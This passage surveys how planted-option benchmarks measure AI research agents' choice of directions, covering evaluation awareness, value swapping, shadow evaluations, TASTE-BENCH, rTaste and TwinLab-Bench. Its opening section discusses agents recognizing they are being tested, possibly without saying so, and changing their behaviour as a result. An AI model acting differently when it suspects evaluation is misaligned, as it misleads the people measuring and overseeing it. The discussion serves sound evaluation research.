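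Measuring whether agents recognize that they are being tested requires a rule for what counts as recognition. *Trilemma* (2026), which tests AI office assistants, counts statements that the situation is artificial, reasoning about what the scenario's author wants, and doubts that the people are real. It doesn't count an agent that suspects a colleague of testing it or calls a decision "a test of my judgement". *Value Leakage* (2026) rates awareness on a scale from 1 to 7 and treats reasoning about why the test exists as a sign of deeper awareness. Telling recognition apart from ordinary talk of tests would be harder in machine-learning projects, where "test", "evaluation" and "benchmark" are everyday words. Both methods miss agents that recognize the test but don't write that they do.

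Recognizing that a task is a test could raise or lower an agent's score. An agent that suspects a hidden improvement might inspect the data loader more carefully than it would in real work, while one that suspects traps might avoid every promising idea. The warning about decoys in the security codebases likewise helped in some ways and hurt in others. A designer could estimate the effect by telling half of the agents that the project is a test with planted options. If their choices match those of the other half, recognition that agents don't mention probably matters little.

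### Remedies and their limits

Random names, like those in *Causal Discovery Bench*, remove the associations that labels carry, but they also remove knowledge that a good researcher would use. Losing such knowledge may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when Kuroki and colleagues hid the descriptions of the reaction mechanisms. A test with random names therefore measures how well an agent learns from results, but not how well it combines them with prior knowledge.

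A designer can also ask a model to guess the high-value option from the names and descriptions alone. Guesses no better than chance suggest that the text doesn't give away the answer. A higher success rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have noticed an artificial phrase or may know that cleaning up mislabelled data often helps. Several models should make the guess, and some should first see solved examples from the same generator, since a trained agent would have that advantage.

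Swapping the options' values while keeping their descriptions the same gives a more direct answer. Suppose a project offers a data repair and a larger network. In one version the repair is the high-value option and the network is a dead end, and in the other the reverse is true. Only the data and experimental results differ. If an agent chooses the repair in 90% of runs when it is valuable and in 70% when it is worthless, the evidence changes its choice by only 20 points. The agent would have looked excellent if tested on the first version alone. Swapping values is easy in a simulator but often impossible in a real repository, where the designer can't make a larger network useful at will.

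Matched controls can isolate other cues, such as the order of options or the presence of a note. But each control covers only a cue that the designer thought of, and adds another set of runs. Randomizing the order and varying the number of decoys take much less work, so it makes sense to do both.

The designer can check whether an agent has learned a generator's habits by testing the agent on tasks from a generator it has never seen, preferably one that another team built. The two generators may still share habits if the same language model wrote the material for both. To counter an agent's expectation that something is always hidden, the designer can include tasks with no plant. There must be enough of these tasks for false discoveries to affect the score, and the designer has to show that they contain no large improvement, which takes more work than showing that a planted one exists.

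## How closely can a planted project resemble real research?

A planted project can reproduce some features of real research, such as a misleading early result or a tight budget. The evidence so far doesn't show whether agents that choose well in planted projects also choose well in real ones. In two long real projects, agents dropped ideas after weak tests, or kept refining one idea while other directions went untried. A test built on a list of planted options would mostly not detect these mistakes. Newer benchmarks come closer to real projects by taking decisions from recorded runs, running experiments that agents propose, or rebuilding real laboratories from their records.

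### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors then review the agent's own paper as they would a conference submission. The researchers used two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a model for tables. Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on each question, with $3,000 of model credits and a separate GPU allowance.

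The agents did almost all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, often artificial datasets, then dropped them when the results were poor. On the personas question, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. On the tables question, the agent's early detectors failed, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer objected that a few failed attempts don't support such a broad conclusion.

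Both agents made small corrections: they reran experiments and added checks, and one noticed a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main result. But neither started again with a new approach, although the AI reviewer built into the setup never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Instead, they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent, so a shortage of credits doesn't explain the failure.

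The setup may have contributed to it. The agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't just report that they had found nothing, which makes a paper about negative results an obvious alternative. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Another run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems, although that agent used up its credits in just over two days.

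These runs suggest that agents can stay in a dead end too long, or make a good direction look like a dead end by testing it badly. Nobody knows whether the ideas the agents dropped would have worked, so we can't calculate their regret. A designer could plant a high-value option that is easy to mistake for a dead end, for example one whose benefit is large on the full dataset but doesn't appear in a quick test on a small one.

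### A hundred experiments on one architecture

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent had to improve an image classifier under the unusual constraint that the network could use attention only between its channels (the features it extracts), not between positions in the image. People wrote the brief and the workflow, and the agent chose each of roughly one hundred experiments.

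One direction in this project was worth far more than the rest. Adding a standard component that the starting network lacked accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points gained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The agent found this direction with its first experiment, so it wasn't hidden like a planted lever. After 13 experiments, progress nearly stopped. Only 6 of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent mostly adjusted settings until Safdar and Saadeldin gave it access to research papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed the code then rose from 5% to 76%.

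The brief listed several directions that the agent never tried on its own initiative, such as learning from a larger model, training in stages of increasing difficulty, and keeping only the strongest attention connections. The agent usually varied its latest success instead. During a later plateau, it wrote in its notes that it needed a "fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another variation of the same design.

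However, when people rewrote the brief to require bold ideas and named five example directions, the agent tried versions of all five, including some it had ignored before. It may have ignored them because of how it understood the instructions, not because it judged them worthless.

The workflow also pushed the agent towards small steps. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if the score improved and otherwise discarded it. Under this rule, it couldn't maintain two designs side by side, return to an earlier one, or combine two changes that had each failed alone. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the workflow, but this is their interpretation of a single run. If a planted project used the same rule, its results would reflect the rule as well as the agent.

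### Taking decisions from recorded runs

Neither project shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Pan and colleagues come closer to showing this by collecting decisions where agents had already tried two directions. Their benchmark, TASTE-BENCH, has 502 questions, 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research. Each question gives the task, the record of an agent's work up to a decision, and two possible next steps. The tested model picks one without seeing what happened afterwards.

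The questions come from 2,677 attempts at 517 coding tasks and 1,132 runs on 47 AI research tasks that METR had published. Some compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task at the point where they diverged. Others come from a single run in which one approach clearly failed and the agent then succeeded with another.

In one research question, the agent has to repair a language model in which someone has damaged the table that turns words into numbers. It can either retrain that table alone or multiply the whole table by different amounts. Retraining reduced the model's error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the best rescaling reduced it only to 10.1.

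A language model searched the runs and proposed 4,657 possible decisions, of which 1,809 met the rules for a fair question. Pan and colleagues then filtered the questions twice, using the same four models as judges both times. They first showed the judges only the two proposed steps and removed any question that all four answered correctly. They then showed the judges the complete record, including the outcomes, and kept only the questions on which all four agreed with the answer key.

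The first filter is meant to remove questions whose wording reveals the answer, but it keeps a question even if three of the four judges guess the answer. Detailed results are available for the 124 coding questions that compare two attempts. On these, each judge guessed right between 35% and 64% of the time, compared with 76% to 86% before filtering. Other models might do better than these scores, which are close to chance, because the filter removed the questions that these four models could guess.

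Two people also reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected. They had a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgments, and 170 of those agreed with the answer key. Each answer in the key rests on the outcome of only one or two runs, so a good direction that an agent carried out badly could count as the worse one. The instructions for finding decisions exclude such cases, but a model had to recognize them from the record.

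To test whether the decisions matter, Pan and colleagues told a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, the right choice at each recorded decision in 41 coding tasks. Its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. This is good evidence that the choices affect the result, but the right choice in a coding task often describes part of the solution, so some of the gain may come from being told that part.

Each model answers every question twice, with the two steps in opposite order, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, averaged over the coding and research questions.

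Comparing this result with 25% makes it look better than it is, because a model that always prefers the same step for an irrelevant reason would score about 50%. If we count each answer separately, that model and one that guesses at random would both be right about 50% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 65.2% of the time.

### How late the deciding evidence appears

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 judge how far into the later work someone would need to see before the right choice became clear.

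| What makes the right choice clear | Questions | Mean accuracy of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact that is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
| Several visible hints taken together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or longer work | 69 | 21.0% |

Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, and neither change is distinguishable from zero.

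The models were probably not just guessing on the hardest questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave different answers in the two orders on only 54 of the 502 questions, but it was right both times on only 15 of the 69 hardest. If it was as consistent on those as elsewhere, it chose the worse step both times on about two-thirds of them. These decisions therefore resemble decoys, since the worse step looked better at the time. This is partly a result of how the benchmark selects questions, since many start from a direction that an agent chose and later abandoned.

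The delay may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. GPT-5.5, one of the tested models, assigned the four levels while seeing the right answers. The mix of question types also differs between levels. Comparisons of two coding attempts, the easiest type, make up 72 of the 158 questions in the first row but only 3 of the 69 in the last.

A designer of planted tasks could measure the delay more directly, as the share of the budget that a competent investigator needs before the evidence separates an option from its rivals. The designer should report this share for every option. Suppose an agent has 20 runs, and a decoy adds 2 points in short tests but nothing after full training. If an old log already shows the gain disappearing, the delay is zero. If the agent needs four runs of full training to find out, the delay is 20% of the budget.

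The designer could build both versions with the same payoffs and measure how much worse agents do because of the delay alone. Without that measurement, two benchmarks could report the same regret even though one mainly tests whether agents read the available evidence and the other whether they can predict results they haven't seen.

### Running every experiment an agent proposes

In TASTE-BENCH, as in most planted tasks, the agent chooses from options that someone else wrote. In *rTaste*, the agents proposed the options, and other agents then tried to carry out every one. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing and wrote five small experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. They set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five. Three models later judged the results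 of the 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

The agents' rankings were only slightly informative. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, trailing the top-ranked one by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15).

The forecasts were more accurate than assuming that every experiment has the average chance of passing. Their Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for that simple rule. But a fresh copy of the same model forecast about equally well after seeing only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, so the agents' extra reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

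Half of the technically sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave clear evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while 20% of those that passed were inconclusive. Passing also depended on where the agent had set the threshold. Agents ran four experiments on whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three passed a threshold of 5 percentage points, but the fourth missed a threshold of 8.

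These results are weaker evidence about prioritization than they may seem. All the judgments came from models, which rated the experiments' value after seeing the outcomes. No human researchers did the same task for comparison. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences for them.

### Rebuilding a laboratory from its records

Wan and Zhu try to combine a designer's control with data from real laboratories. In the 52 tasks of TwinLab-Bench, described earlier, an agent can request experiments of its own design, including some the laboratory never ran.

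The main difficulty is answering these requests realistically. When a language model simulated the laboratory using only the task description, its answers deviated from the real records 41% of the time. With the raw records, they deviated 14% of the time. The final system also uses programs fitted to each laboratory's measurements, which reduced the rate to 2%.

Wan and Zhu tested answers about new experiments by hiding some recorded conditions in three tasks and rebuilding the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% for hidden conditions between the remaining ones and 2.47% for those outside their range. The system should therefore be fairly reliable near the measured conditions, but this test can't show how well it handles very different experiments.

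Wan and Zhu also changed the hidden cause in some tasks without changing any of the files the agent received, which resembles swapping the values of planted options. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause. This suggests that agents mostly relied on their measurements and not on memory or surface cues. When two models had no budget for experiments, neither passed any tasks.

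The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 points out of 100, compared with 97.8 for a route that experts took in the records. Most budgets were one to three times what that route needed, and doubling the budget turned only two of Claude Opus 5.5's failed runs into passes. In some tasks, the right answer is that the budget can't settle the question, so an agent can earn credit for admitting that it has no answer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't do.

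TwinLab-Bench still can't produce a regret score, because it scores the agent's conclusions and evidence and doesn't assign a payoff to every possible direction. In most of its tasks, the agent judges which of a laboratory's existing conclusions hold up, which is only part of choosing what to research. Each task also needs its own fitted programs, so building one takes much more work than writing another simple simulator.

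### An older parallel in software testing

Software engineers have a similar problem when they want to know how well their tests find faults. They can plant faults, often by having a program make small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and then count how many the tests catch.

The same idea can be used to estimate how many real faults remain. If engineers plant *S* faults, and the tests find *s* of them along with *n* real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is

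*N* = *nS*/*s*

Suppose the tests find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones. Assuming real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, we estimate that there are 50 real faults, so 10 remain. But if the tests catch only half of the real faults, there are 80 in total and 40 remain.

Planted faults can be useful even if they look nothing like real ones, as long as tests that catch more planted faults also catch more real faults. Engineers can check this by running the same sets of tests on planted faults and on known real faults in old versions of a program. Planted research projects need the same kind of check.

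The parallel fails in several ways. An agent can learn a designer's habits, whereas a fixed set of tests stays the same however an engineer usually plants faults. The value of a research direction varies in degree and depends on the budget and on what else the agent does, while a test either catches a fault or doesn't. Most importantly, software projects keep records of real faults and their repairs, which provide an answer key, but research projects rarely record what an abandoned direction would have achieved.

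### What simple planted tasks do better

The best argument for simple tasks is that they can show why an agent failed. In the shadow evaluations, the researchers had complete logs of their agents' work but disagreed about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgment or settling on an idea too early. In a planted task, a designer can change one possible cause and repeat the test hundreds of times. The experiment with fictional document collections separated the effect of failed searches from the effect of a long context in this way.

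A designer can also run a short planted task enough times to report a reliable average, which reduces the effect of luck. Each shadow evaluation, by contrast, took six days, thousands of dollars and an expert reviewer's time, and produced a single grade. Safdar and Saadeldin can't tell whether a second ten-week run would have gone the same way.

### What simple planted tasks leave out

In the shadow evaluations, the agents struggled most with finding a new approach after their first ideas had apparently failed. A list of options would have given them the next idea.

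This limitation is the hardest to remove, because once agents can propose anything, the designer no longer knows what every option is worth. Running every proposal, as *rTaste* does, solves this for small experiments. Proposing and running a set of five experiments cost about $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team. The cost would soon be too high for experiments that take days.

Giving each option a fixed value is another simplification. In the architecture project, blending pairs of training images reduced accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and for which the agent used a larger network. Two other training choices also helped on one dataset and hurt on the other, although differences in the training procedure may explain part of this. The agent carried its old settings over to the new dataset and didn't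 recheck them until people prompted it to. A designer who had measured every option on two datasets could switch from one to the other halfway through a planted project to test whether an agent rechecks its settings.

Simple tasks also tend to give no credit for an informative failure, but this objection applies mainly when the options are independent. Suppose a two-run test fails and rules out two other options that would have taken three runs each. The agent can spend those six runs on better work, and a payoff measured over the whole project will include that benefit. If the options are unrelated, the same failure saves no runs. Designers should therefore include some options that share an underlying cause, and measure how much an agent should be able to learn about the others from one result.

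### Testing whether planted tasks predict real choices

None of these studies tested the same agents on both planted options and a real project. Researchers could measure each agent's regret in several planted projects, then give the same agents real projects and record which directions each one chose. A separate, competent agent would then carry out all the proposed directions several times. If planted tasks are valid measures of prioritization, agents with lower regret should choose directions that turn out to be worth more.

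Such a result could also arise because stronger models do better at almost everything. The planted score would therefore have to predict real choices better than an ordinary coding benchmark does, and showing this would require many models. Across 11 models, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between scores on TASTE-BENCH and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.89. With 40 models and the same correlation, the interval would still run from about 0.40 to 0.79, and models from the same company aren't fully independent.

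It may be easier to change one thing about a single model and see whether the effect carries over to real projects. Suppose a short summary of failed attempts helps the model leave planted dead ends after two runs instead of four. Researchers could give the model the same kind of summary in half of a set of real projects and see whether it abandons poor directions sooner in those. They would also have to check that the abandoned directions were poor, since a model that gives up on everything sooner would otherwise seem to have improved.
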